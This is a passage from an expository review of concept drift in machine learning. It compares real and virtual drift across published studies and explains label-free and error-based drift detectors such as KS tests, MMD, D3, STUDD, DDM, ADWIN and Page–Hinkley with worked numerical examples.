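The researchers used five recorded streams (card payments, electricity, web traffic, forest cover and the weather in Nebraska) and five synthetic ones from standard generators, which are programs that produce examples by a known rule. The generators provide only real drift, so the researchers added virtual drift by sampling some regions of the input space more heavily than others. All the virtual drift in the recorded streams was natural, but in some tests the researchers strengthened the real drift by flipping labels in parts of the input space. For card payments and web traffic, the natural real drift was too weak, so they used flipped labels alone.

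Hinder and colleagues tested logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a small neural network, a random forest, and nearest neighbours, which classifies a point by the known points closest to it. They trained each model on 400 examples and tested it on three sets of 200, one without drift, one with real drift and one with virtual drift. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which a model cannot inflate by always predicting the more common class. They repeated this 500 times per stream and counted how often a model scored lower on a drifted test set than on the undrifted one. If drift had no effect, that would happen about half the time by chance.

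Both kinds of drift lowered the scores of all five types of model. The effect was very strong on the synthetic streams, where real drift did more harm than virtual drift, as is commonly claimed. The effect was much weaker on the recorded streams, where virtual drift was slightly more harmful for every type except the support vector machine. Flipping labels cannot have caused this result, because it made the real drift more severe than it naturally was. On the three streams that also had usable natural real drift, with no labels flipped, virtual drift harmed all five types more than real drift did.

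This is good evidence against the claim as a general rule, but the measure leaves out the size of the losses. Suppose virtual drift lowers a model's score by 0.02 in nine runs out of ten, while real drift lowers it by 0.30 in seven out of ten and has no effect in the other three. By this measure, virtual drift would rank as more harmful, although the average loss from real drift would be more than ten times as large.

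The random forest may also have biased the comparison. Where the early batch contained few inputs like the late ones, the "early rule" for late inputs is partly extrapolation, which is the overlap problem again. And if the forest smoothed over small differences between the batches, the real drift it produced would be milder than in the original stream. Hinder and colleagues recommend cross-validating the forest, which tests it on examples held back from training. This can show that the forest predicts well within each batch, but not that it is right about combinations of input and batch that never occurred.

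Drift detectors often detect drift late, so a training set can contain examples from two concepts. In another experiment, Hinder and colleagues trained one model on 400 examples from a single concept and another on the same kind of data plus 200 examples from a drifted concept, then tested both on the original concept. On most synthetic streams, adding examples from real drift lowered the score in more than 85% of the runs. Adding examples from virtual drift usually helped the more flexible models and hurt the two linear ones, probably because one straight boundary could not fit both sets of inputs. On the recorded streams without flipped labels, the larger training set helped more often than it hurt for both kinds of drift, apparently because the natural changes in the rule were small enough that the additional examples were still useful despite being slightly wrong.

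### Differences between places and changes over time

Liu and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They built a benchmark, WhyShift, from five tables of census and traffic records, and tested 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations. In a typical test, they trained a model on data from one American state, applied it in another, and used Cai and colleagues' method to split the loss of accuracy. Differences in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs of places or periods where accuracy fell by more than 8 points.

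In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a model trained in California to predict whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from a change in P(Y|X). The people most affected were graduates in management, education, finance and law, jobs in which communication matters. The researchers suspected that language was involved, and adding each person's English proficiency to the inputs reduced the loss to 2.1 points. English proficiency had been a hidden context of the kind Widmer and Kubat described. Adding it did not noticeably help the same model in South Dakota, where the relevant difference from California was presumably not language.

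They suggest that missing features explain the general pattern. A photograph of a cat contains nearly everything needed to label it, while a row of census data leaves out much of what determines a person's income. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation for why changes in P(Y|X) are common in tables. All 7,650 of its comparisons are also between places.

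Liu and colleagues focus on differences between places, which is probably the main reason they disagree with Hinder and colleagues. Puerto Rico and California differ in language, law and cost of living, whereas most unrecorded factors stay the same in California from one year to the next. Only one of the seven comparisons Liu and colleagues highlight is over time. In it, a model trained on data from New York in 2010 to predict who has public health insurance was tested on data from 2017. It lost 6.4 points of accuracy, and changes in P(Y|X) accounted for only 13% of that loss. Changes over time were the only natural case in which they found a prominent effect of P(X). The two studies therefore reach similar conclusions about change over time, which is the kind of change that concept drift is about.

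The two studies also selected cases differently. Liu and colleagues took their 87% from pairs with large losses, and the comparison between 2010 and 2017 would not have passed their 8-point threshold. Both studies could be right if real drift tends to cause rare but large losses and virtual drift tends to cause frequent small ones. Real drift would then dominate a sample of large losses, while virtual drift would account for most of the cases in a count of how often scores fall.

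The amount of training data may matter too. Hinder and colleagues trained their models on 400 examples, while Liu and colleagues trained their Californian model on 20,000. More data from the old concept can repair much of the damage from virtual drift if the inputs overlap and the model is flexible enough, but it doesn't help when the rule has changed. A ranking of the two kinds of drift based on small training sets therefore shouldn't be applied to large ones. For a model that stays in one place, the assumption that virtual drift is secondary has little support, though the evidence against it comes from only five recorded streams and one pair of census years. The rule is more likely to differ when a model is moved to a new place.

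### Static models in use

Other researchers have measured how static models perform as they age. In the best-known test of this kind, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. Each model forecast a number, such as the next day's temperature. For each simulated deployment, the researchers trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date, tested it a random number of days later, and divided its average squared error at that age by its error when new. Of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, 91% got worse with age.

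Some models declined gradually. Others worked well for a year or more and then failed abruptly, and in some the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew. Different models could age very differently on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after about a year while a linear model remained accurate. Vela and colleagues had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target, so they concluded that this ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain.

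That conclusion goes too far. By the formula for E_t, a fixed model's expected error cannot rise unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes, and the same holds for squared error. A smooth curve of flight delays over the years does not rule out such changes, because the relation between the delays and the inputs can change while the delays themselves look much the same. The only real exception is that neighbouring days resemble each other, so a test right after training can understate a model's error even if nothing drifts in the long run. The contrast between the neural network and the linear model does show that the same drift can make one model's error much worse and leave another's unaffected.

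Vela and colleagues did not separate virtual from real drift, but one of their results looks like virtual drift. A neural network trained on only three months of weather data had errors that rose and fell with the seasons, with higher peaks than those of a network trained on a full year. This was probably because the first network was repeatedly given kinds of weather that were not in its training data.

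*High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to using AI in pathology, warns against reading the 91% figure as the share of pathology tools that will decay, a reading sometimes applied to all models. Models can age slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports a test in Hong Kong's public hospitals, in which models each trained on a single year of data from 2008 to 2017 predicted which intensive-care patients would die in 2018. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.852, the one trained on 2017 data scored 0.878, and the best, trained on 2013 data, scored 0.881.

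AUROC can hide damage because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict which emergency patients a hospital near Perth, Western Australia, would admit. The model was trained on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then run unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the early data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. But the hospital would use such a model to plan beds, by adding up the patients' probabilities of admission each day. The average gap between this sum and the true number of admissions rose from 0.04 beds a day to 7.42, about an eighth of daily admissions. Retraining twice a year reduced the gap to 4.02.

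The inputs had certainly changed. The mix of presenting complaints differed strongly from the training period in all but one quarter, and a classifier distinguishing visits in the old period from those in the new one reached an AUROC of 0.70. Williams and colleagues attribute the growing bed error to these changes, but their data are not enough to establish the cause. If the model's probabilities had been right for every kind of patient, their sum would have matched the expected number of admissions under any mix. Virtual drift could therefore have caused a systematic error only if the model was already wrong about some patients in ways that used to cancel out. Suppose it overstated the risk by 5 points for limb injuries and understated it by 5 points for chest pain. With equal numbers of each, the errors balance. If 140 of 200 daily patients have limb injuries and the other 60 have chest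 pain, the model predicts four admissions too many. Real drift could also explain the error. Doctors may have begun to admit different patients during the pandemic, for instance, and the worst quarter coincided with the state's first large wave of COVID-19. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing predicted and actual admissions among similar patients in both periods.

Changes in class frequencies can make a model look worse than it is. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that predicts which claims an insurer will refuse. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision (the share of flagged claims that are actually refused) across thresholds, was 0.881 in the first month of testing and 0.777 over the full twelve. The share of refused claims was 45% in the first month and 33% over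 the year, and precision falls with that share even if the model flags the same fraction of each class as before. A classifier that flags 80% of refused claims and 10% of paid ones has a precision of 87% at the higher share and 80% at the lower. AUROC does not depend on the share, and it fell by only 0.035. Much of the apparent decline is therefore consistent with label shift, which is itself real drift when the classes overlap. The two scores can't show how much of the remaining loss came from new kinds of claims and how much from new decisions by the insurer.

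The same ambiguity affects a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. *From model failure to system harm* notes that, over time, a smaller share of the model's warnings proved correct and false alarms increased. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* names shifts in patient characteristics and changes in how common the outcome is as the two main causes of such declines in general. Either one would lower the share of correct warnings.

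An average over all patients can also hide severe losses of performance in small groups. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, doctors began ordering two blood tests less often, BNP (used to detect heart failure) and D-dimer (used to detect clots). After the change in BNP testing, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases. Ordering fewer tests changes the model's inputs, which is virtual drift. It may also cause real drift, because if doctors now reserve a test for patients who worry them, the same result comes from a sicker group than before. The study's alarms did not use patients'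 outcomes, so they could not distinguish virtual drift from real drift.

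## What can be detected without labels

The alarms in the Toronto study needed no patient outcomes, which makes such alarms attractive wherever labels arrive late. An input-only detector compares an old window of inputs, often from the training period, with a recent one, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. It therefore tests for virtual drift, and it can detect real drift only if P(X) changes along with P(Y|X).

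### Comparing old inputs with new ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the windows on a single numerical feature. For every value v, it computes the shares of old and new inputs that are at or below v. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose five old payments were for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 euros, and five new ones are for 25, 45, 60, 70 and 80. At 50 euros, the shares are 100% and 40%. No other value gives a larger gap, so the statistic is 0.6.

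If nothing had changed, any five of these ten amounts would have been equally likely to be the old ones. There are 252 ways to choose five from ten, and 90 of them give a gap of 0.6 or more. A gap this large would arise by chance 36% of the time, so it is no evidence of drift. Larger windows make the test much more sensitive. With 2,000 payments in each window, a gap of just over 0.06 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

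Payments have many features, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. Fifty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) uses a rate of 0.1% for each feature, which would reduce the chance of at least one false alarm across fifty features to about 5%.

Testing features one at a time also misses changes in the relationships between them. Suppose half of the old payments were small and domestic and half were large and foreign, while half of the new ones are small and foreign and half are large and domestic. The shares of small payments and foreign payments are both still 50%, so two separate KS tests would detect no change.

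Kernel two-sample tests compare all the features at once. A kernel k is a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity within each window with the similarity between them:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

An analyst can code small and domestic as 0 and large and foreign as 1, and measure the similarity of two payments as e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them. Two payments from the same window are identical half the time and differ in both features the other half, so their average similarity is (1 + 0.14)/2 = 0.57. Payments from different windows always differ in exactly one feature, so their similarity is 0.37. MMD² is the sum of the two within-window averages minus twice the between-window average, or 0.57 + 0.57 − 0.74 = 0.40.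 It would be zero if the distributions were identical. Shuffling the inputs between the windows many times and recomputing MMD² each time shows how large a value chance could produce.

D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and measures its AUROC. This requires no manual labelling because each input's arrival time is known. If P(X) is unchanged, no classifier can do better than guess on inputs it was not trained on, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari (2023), in *A Robust Drift Detection Algorithm with High Accuracy and Low False Positives*, give D3's alarm threshold as 0.75 and note that timestamps must be removed from the inputs, since they would make the task trivial. The classifier that separated old from new hospital visits near Perth reached 0.70, so it would have raised no alarm at this threshold, although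 the hospital's bed forecasts had become much worse.

### Drift as dependence on time

D3 succeeds when the inputs carry information about when they arrived. Hinder and colleagues treat time as a random variable T and prove that the inputs X drift if and only if X and T are statistically dependent. If half of all payments were made in January and 10% of all payments are foreign, then under independence 5% of all payments would be foreign payments made in January. If only 3% are, then 6% of the January payments were foreign, compared with 14% of the others, so P(X) has changed.

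A detector can therefore test directly whether the inputs depend on time, without first choosing two windows to compare. This helps because some windows hide the change. If foreign payments rise every weekend and fall every Monday, two windows of one full week each will look the same. The test also helps locate a change. Engineers have looked for anomalies such as leaks in water networks by finding the sensors whose readings depend most strongly on time. In this case the operator wants to know about the change in the inputs itself and may not be using a classifier.

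Testing for real drift, which is dependence between Y and T once X is known, requires values of Y.

### Why pure real drift leaves no trace in the inputs

Consider any detector that uses only inputs, however sophisticated. It receives n old inputs and m new ones and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Let R be the set of all input sequences that trigger an alarm. If the inputs are independent draws, the probability of an alarm is

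Pr(alarm) = Σ P_t(x_1) … P_t(x_n) P_u(x_{n+1}) … P_u(x_{n+m}), summed over all sequences in R.

P(Y|X) does not appear in this formula. In pure real drift, P_u(X) equals P_t(X), so the sum equals the detector's false-alarm rate, as it would if nothing had changed. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate still raises an alarm 5% of the time after P(Y|X) changes. Larger windows don't change this. The result also holds when the inputs are not independent, as long as their joint distribution is the same as it would have been without the drift.

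Giving the detector access to the deployed model does not help when the input distribution is unchanged. The model's training ended before the drift, so its predictions and confidence scores are fixed functions of the inputs, and their distribution is unchanged too. The same is true of any second model trained only on data from before the drift.

Suppose payments are equally likely to be for any amount up to 100 euros, and those above 50 are fraudulent. A model learns this rule perfectly. Then the labels swap, so that payments below 50 are fraudulent and the rest are genuine. The model's error rate rises from 0 to 100%, but the distribution of amounts stays the same, so a detector that uses only the inputs cannot detect the change. An evaluation that counts any alarm after the swap as a detection could still give the detector credit. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the detector has a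 64% chance of raising at least one alarm in the next 20 independent tests, whether or not the labels swap.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, trained a model on the first 30 days of a set of 590,540 card payments and monitored it for five more 30-day windows. Label-free measures of the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty fed into a combined score from 0 to 1 for how far a company could rely on its evidence about the model. Adding noise to three features changed the combined score in all five windows. Relabelling more and more frauds as genuine, with the features unchanged, did not change it in any window, although by the last one the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of frauds caught, was 0.008 instead of 0.142.

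That null result could not have come out differently, because the monitors received the same numbers as in the undisturbed run. The 100% success with noise relied on a comparison with an undisturbed copy of the same month, which a company does not have. A third, more informative run combined milder noise with changed labels. In the last window, its label-free score was better than with strong noise alone (0.159 against 0.105), but the score computed with true labels was much worse (0.037 against 0.121). Anyone relying on the label-free score would have picked the wrong case as the more urgent.

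Most real drift probably affects the inputs somewhat, but the effect can be too small to detect. Frauds made up about 0.2% of the payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. If every thief changed methods and honest customers behaved as before, the share of payments below any given amount would change by at most 0.2 percentage points. The KS gap would therefore be at most 0.002, and a test at the 5% level would need about 925,000 payments in each window for a gap that size to be significant. The gap would be even smaller if thieves imitated ordinary purchases.

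### Alarms about harmless changes

P(X) can also change without making the model worse. In the subscription business, losing nearly all the students would have lowered the error rate from 3.4% to about 2.3%, yet an input-only detector might well have raised an alarm.

Fuccellaro and colleagues used artificial changes to measure how often detectors that don't use labels raise alarms when accuracy has hardly changed. They took 13 standard datasets, shuffled each to remove any existing drift, and trained a random forest. They then added noise to, or shuffled the values of, either the least important quarter of the forest's features or the most important quarter. On a census dataset, accuracy stayed at 85% when they disturbed the least important features and fell to 28% or 59%, depending on the method, when they disturbed the most important. With noise in the least important features, the KS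 test, MMD and D3 raised alarms on all the datasets, although accuracy had hardly changed on most of them.

Such alarms are expensive if each one leads the operator to buy labels and retrain. Cerqueira and colleagues simulated this on 19 recorded streams, with a fresh batch of labels after every alarm. On 13 of them, KS tests on the individual features triggered so often that the operator would have had to label more than 90% of the stream. The frequent retraining improved accuracy, where this method ranked best among those that needed no labels for detection, but an operator who retrains almost continuously has little use for a detector.

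### Relying on the model's confidence

One way to avoid detecting changes in features the model doesn't use is to test its outputs instead of its inputs. *Change with Delayed Labeling* (Žliobaitė, 2010) did this with standard two-sample tests, including KS. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, the method compares either the predicted probabilities or the final decisions in two windows. The old window can stay fixed, which suits gradual drift, or slide just behind the new one, which suits abrupt drift. The method can miss a harmful change if the new inputs happen to produce the same mix of outputs as the old ones.

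Confidence-based performance estimation goes further and estimates the error rate itself. If a model reports 98% confidence in a prediction, the method counts 0.02 expected errors, and it averages these over all the new inputs. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its 98% predictions really are right 98% of the time. Suppose the subscription model correctly reports 98% confidence for households and 70% for students:

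| Situation | True error | Estimated error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% students | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 40% students | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| 40% students, now harder to predict | 19.2% | 13.2% |

The method measures the damage from virtual drift exactly, without new labels, but misses all the damage from real drift. Even under pure virtual drift, the calibration has to hold for each kind of customer. Otherwise, errors that used to cancel out can stop doing so, as may have happened in the Perth hospital. Checking the calibration requires true labels, and Solozobov points out that calibration tends to fail when the concept has changed, which is when the estimate matters most.

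Solozobov also discusses a proposal to count the inputs near the model's decision boundary. The proposal assumes that a change in the relationship between inputs and labels will produce more cases the model is unsure about. That is a poor assumption in fraud detection, because thieves want the model to confidently classify their payments as genuine.

### Imitating the model

Cerqueira and colleagues' method, STUDD, uses a second model. The deployed model, the "teacher", learns from labelled examples. A "student" model then learns to reproduce the classes the teacher predicts for the same training inputs. After deployment, both models receive each new input. An ordinary error-based detector tracks their disagreements instead of errors, and raises an alarm if the disagreements become more frequent. The student learned to imitate the teacher on familiar inputs, so it should do worse on unfamiliar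 ones.

STUDD raised few alarms in the 19-stream experiment. On a stream of images from the Rialto bridge in Venice, the operator needed labels for 21% of the data with STUDD, and the model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.38. (Kappa is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.) Feature-by-feature KS tests required labelling the whole stream and gave a kappa of 0.34, while a static model scored 0.30. Across the 16 streams where a detector with immediate access to all labels raised an alarm, STUDD missed the drift in three and gave no false alarms. These counts treat the fully labelled detector's first alarm as the moment of drift, because nobody knows when the recorded streams really changed.

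STUDD assumes that harmful drift will bring inputs on which the two models disagree. On a stream of bicycle rentals, the teacher's kappa fell to 0 at one point, but the student still imitated it perfectly, so STUDD raised no alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues say this happened because the teacher was too predictable. A model that always gives the same answer is easy to imitate, however bad its answers are. A better teacher would not remove the limit, because if the labels swapped while the inputs stayed the same, both models would keep giving the same predictions and the student's error would not change. Cerqueira and colleagues accept that STUDD can only capture changes that affect the inputs.

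### Watching the regions of a decision tree

The Real-Drift Detector of Fuccellaro and colleagues looks for input changes in regions that matter for classification. It trains a decision tree on labelled data, which divides the inputs into regions called leaves, and keeps the leaves in which at least 80% of the training examples belong to one class. For each kept leaf with at least 20 old and 20 new inputs, it tests whether the spread of each feature has changed. A leaf counts as drifting if the test finds a change in at least 30% of its features. The detector raises an alarm when drifting leaves make up a large enough share, with purer leaves weighted more heavily.

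The detector is based on the assumption that real drift tends to move inputs from one leaf to another, where they stand out from the inputs already there. In the 13-dataset experiment, it did not flag most disturbances to unimportant features. It detected most disturbances to important features on the recorded datasets, but missed those made by shuffling on the synthetic data. It had the best balance of hits and false alarms on 7 of the 10 recorded datasets.

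The detector's name overstates what it can detect. Fuccellaro and colleagues call drift "real" when it lowers a model's accuracy, and they produced every case of it by altering inputs. Swapping labels would not change the inputs in any leaf, so the detector would miss it. The detector can also miss harmful virtual drift, because it compares the inputs within each leaf but not how many arrive there. If more students sign up with the subscription business but resemble the earlier students, the spread of inputs within each leaf could stay the same while the error rate rises.

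*Drift Detection* (Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari, 2024) makes a stronger assumption in order to track the decision boundary itself. It assumes that the data are normally distributed and fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to them. Suppose that genuine payments cluster around 30 euros and frauds around 200, and that the clusters are equally large and wide. The best boundary is then halfway between them, at 115 euros. If the upper cluster moves to 100 euros, the boundary should move to 65, which can be calculated from the inputs alone. But this is correct only if the upper cluster still consists of frauds, which cannot be confirmed from the inputs.

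### Labelling a small sample

Even a few true labels provide information about P(Y|X) that no number of inputs alone can. If the subscription business checks the true labels of 200 randomly chosen customers, it should expect about 7 mistakes at the original error rate of 3.4%, give or take 2 or 3. At an error rate of 19.2%, it should expect about 38, too many to plausibly be due to chance. Detecting a smaller change takes more labels. The business would need about 900 to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 3.4% to 5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

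Random samples are less efficient when one class is rare, since 1,000 random card payments contain only about two frauds. The card company could check the 100 riskiest payments and one in every 1,000 of the rest, then count each payment sampled from the rest 1,000 times. The resulting estimate is correct on average but very unstable, because a single missed fraud in the sample counts as 1,000.

An input alarm is a good reason to take an extra sample of true labels. But a company that samples only after such alarms will catch pure real drift only by chance. Solozobov therefore recommends checking true labels at regular intervals, shorter than the longest period of undetected failure the company can tolerate. In Cerqueira and colleagues' experiments, the share of labels available mattered more than how late they came. STUDD did better than error-based detectors with delayed labels only when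 few labels were available.

Sampling also works only if someone can find out the true outcome now. A cardholder can say today whether a payment was genuine, but a lender that predicts bankruptcy can at best extrapolate from early outcomes. A card company can also extrapolate, using complaints. If customers usually report 40% of frauds within a week, 60 reports about last week's payments suggest about 150 frauds. The estimate is reliable only if customers keep reporting at the same speed. If a new banking app prompts them to report 60% of frauds within a week, 100 frauds will produce 60 reports, and the company will overestimate fraud by half.

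## Detecting drift from prediction errors

A shop that forecasts its food sales learns the true answer to every prediction within a day, so it can watch the model's error rate directly without paying for a sample of labels. The usual reason for doing this, given by Bayram and colleagues, is that a model that keeps learning should make fewer mistakes as it sees more examples, as long as the concept stays the same. A marked rise in errors therefore suggests that what the model learned is out of date. This approach can detect pure real drift, which input-only tests cannot, and it ignores changes in features that make no difference to the predictions.

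An error-based detector still misses real drift that leaves the error rate unchanged, as in the earlier example of the shop with two types of payment. It also updates only when labels arrive, so a month's delay in the labels delays the alarm by a month.

### DDM

In 2004 Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which researchers still use as a standard of comparison. DDM treats each prediction as a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with some fixed probability. After i predictions, it computes the share that were wrong, p_i, and the standard deviation that this share would have by chance:

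s_i = √(p_i (1 − p_i) / i).

It also keeps a record of the best performance so far. Whenever p_i + s_i reaches a new low, DDM stores the two values as p_min and s_min. After every new label it then checks two conditions:

warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

alarm: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min.

DDM starts storing incoming examples when it issues a warning. If the errors subside, it treats the warning as false and keeps the old model. If they reach the alarm level, it trains a new model on only the stored examples.

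Suppose a model has made 100 errors in its first 1,000 predictions, its best performance so far. Then p_min is 0.1 and s_min is 0.0095, which puts the warning level at 0.119 and the alarm level at 0.1285. The error rate then jumps to 30%. After 50 more cases, the model has made about 115 errors in 1,050 predictions, so p is 0.1095, s is 0.0096, and their sum just reaches the warning level. The alarm comes about 104 cases after the jump, with 131 errors in 1,104 predictions. The new model starts with the roughly 55 examples seen since the warning, all from the new concept.

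When the alarm goes off, the running error is still below 12%, although the model is currently wrong 30% of the time. The running error is an average over every prediction since the first, so DDM reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. If the same jump came after 10,000 cases, the alarm would take about 310 more cases, and after 100,000 it would take about 960. DDM can also miss small changes. If the error rate in the example rose from 10% to only 12%, the running error could never settle above 12%, so it would normally reach the warning level but not the alarm level. Khan and Sadaoui describe a later version, RDDM, which drops old examples from the statistics and so detects more drifts, and earlier.

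The recorded minimum can also cause false alarms. Suppose DDM begins its checks after 30 predictions, about the number the coin-toss approximation needs. If the model has made no mistakes by then, p_min and s_min are both zero, so the alarm level is zero and the next mistake will raise the alarm. A model with a constant error rate of 5% has a 21% chance of making no mistakes in its first 30 predictions.

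Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams. On one, where the correct classes swapped halfway through, a decision tree finished with an error rate of 8% with DDM and 49% without it. A perceptron, which can only draw a straight boundary, gained at most two percentage points on any of the eight. They also tested DDM on electricity prices from New South Wales, a dataset in which nobody knows when drift occurred. A tree trained on all the earlier data had an error rate of 23.5% on the final week, compared with 19.9% for one trained on the recent examples that DDM selected. The best of 133 training windows, which the researchers could identify only by looking at the answers, gave 19.0%. DDM never raised an alarm on census data from a single point in time, which the researchers took as evidence that it resists false alarms.

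### ADWIN and Page–Hinkley

With DDM, the start of the comparison period is wherever the last alarm left it. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data determine how far back to look. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window W of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and considers every way of cutting it into an older and a newer part. It reports a change if, for any cut, the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

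ε = √( ln(4|W| / δ) / 2m ), where m = n_old × n_new / (n_old + n_new).

Here n_old and n_new are the lengths of the two parts, |W| is the length of the whole window, and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm at each step. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to differ from its expected value, whatever their distribution. The threshold rises with |W| because a window of 1,000 results has 999 possible cuts, and each could cause a false alarm. When a cut passes the test, ADWIN drops the older part. While nothing changes, the window keeps growing. Testing every cut takes a lot of time and memory, so Bifet and Gavaldà also developed a version that uses less of both.

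In the earlier example, the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%. When 200 cases have arrived since the jump, the most favourable cut separates them from the 1,000 earlier ones. With δ = 0.002, this gives m = 167 and ε = 0.21, slightly more than the actual difference of 0.20, so ADWIN needs about 25 more cases to detect the change. The next table shows the delays for longer stable periods, assuming that errors arrive exactly at their expected rates.

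| Cases before the jump | Delay with DDM | Delay with ADWIN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 105 | 225 |
| 10,000 | 310 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 960 | 240 |

ADWIN's detection delay hardly depends on the length of the stable period, because one of its cuts always isolates the latest few hundred results. Unlike DDM, it also reports significant falls in the error rate, which are signs of drift too but rarely require a repair.

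The Page–Hinkley test dates back to a 1954 paper on industrial inspection. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, class it with methods that accumulate evidence until it crosses a threshold. For each prediction, the test takes the error (1 or 0), subtracts the average error so far and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. The allowance makes the total fall slowly while the error rate is stable. When errors become more frequent, the total rises, and the test raises an alarm once the total is more than a chosen threshold above its lowest point.

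### Delay against false alarms

A lower threshold makes the Page–Hinkley test detect drift sooner but raises more false alarms. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after a long stable period and the allowance is 0.005, each case after the jump adds 0.195 to the test's running total on average. The alarm then comes after about 260 cases with a threshold of 50, and after about 100 with a threshold of 20. But the total can also rise by chance. By a standard approximation, if the error rate stayed at 10%, the higher threshold would produce a false alarm about once in 450,000 cases and the lower one about once in 11,000, or some forty times as often.

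*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on synthetic streams of 20,000 examples. Two kinds of stream had real drift at the midpoint, one had pure virtual drift and one had no drift. The learner was a continuously updated logistic model, and each detector ran at its default settings.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Share of drifts missed | Delay when detected (examples) |
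| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDM | 0.65 | 0.05 | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.13 | 0.05 | 90–690 |
| ADWIN | 0.18 | 0.60 on one kind of stream | 56–5,320 |

DDM was the fastest, but it raised alarms in 80% of the runs without drift. Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on streams without drift. None of the DDM settings tried met this condition. One Page–Hinkley setting did, but it missed every drift on SEA, a stream where the correct class depends on a moving threshold. ADWIN still missed 60% of the drifts there.

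Iovine and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about DDM. They ran ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that DDM and Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but responded slowly. ADWIN was among the fastest and detected the most drifts, but raised more false alarms. The two studies differ in their streams and in how they count false alarms. Oda reports false-alarm rates for whole runs, while Iovine and colleagues report the share of alarms that are false and do not penalise a detector for repeating a correct alarm. They also used a different learner, a table of recent class counts that automatically forgets old examples.

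A drift detector's speed and reliability depend on the learner it is paired with, so a ranking of detectors obtained with one learner may not hold for another. Iovine and colleagues showed this on a stream with gradual drift. They paired DDM with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, and then with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. With naive Bayes, DDM raised a false alarm about every 238,000 examples, took 2,689 examples to detect a drift, and missed 70% of drifts. With the tree, it raised a false alarm every 1,408 examples, took 711 examples to detect a drift, and missed 40%. By a combined score, DDM was the best of three detectors with naive Bayes and the worst with the tree.

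Khan and Sadaoui's comparison of 15 methods does not resolve the disagreement, because it omits DDM and reports neither delays nor false alarms. Khan and Sadaoui retrained a model on recent examples after each alarm and measured its AUROC. On streams with abrupt drift, all six window-based detectors, including ADWIN, averaged 0.60 or 0.61 with Hoeffding trees and 0.55 with naive Bayes. On one of these streams, they scored between 0.51 and 0.54 with Hoeffding trees, hardly better than guessing, while an adaptive random forest reached 0.98. The new rules were evidently learnable, so the detectors' low scores probably reflect how the models recovered after an alarm more than when the alarm came. The experiments used windows of only 50 examples.

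Cerqueira and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the alarms themselves. They shuffled seven recorded datasets to remove any existing drift, introduced a change at a random point, and counted an alarm as correct if it came within a set number of examples after the change, between 500 and 2,500 depending on the dataset. They tuned each detector on the other six datasets. One of the changes relabelled every example of one class as another and left the inputs alone, which is pure real drift. When this change was abrupt, ADWIN detected it 47% of the time, DDM 21% and Page–Hinkley 7%. SEED, the best of the 14 detectors, detected it 58% of the time. A method based on a geometric moving average detected all of these changes, but across all the experiments no more than about 8% of its alarms were correct, so an operator who retrained after every alarm would do so at least a dozen times for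 each correct one.

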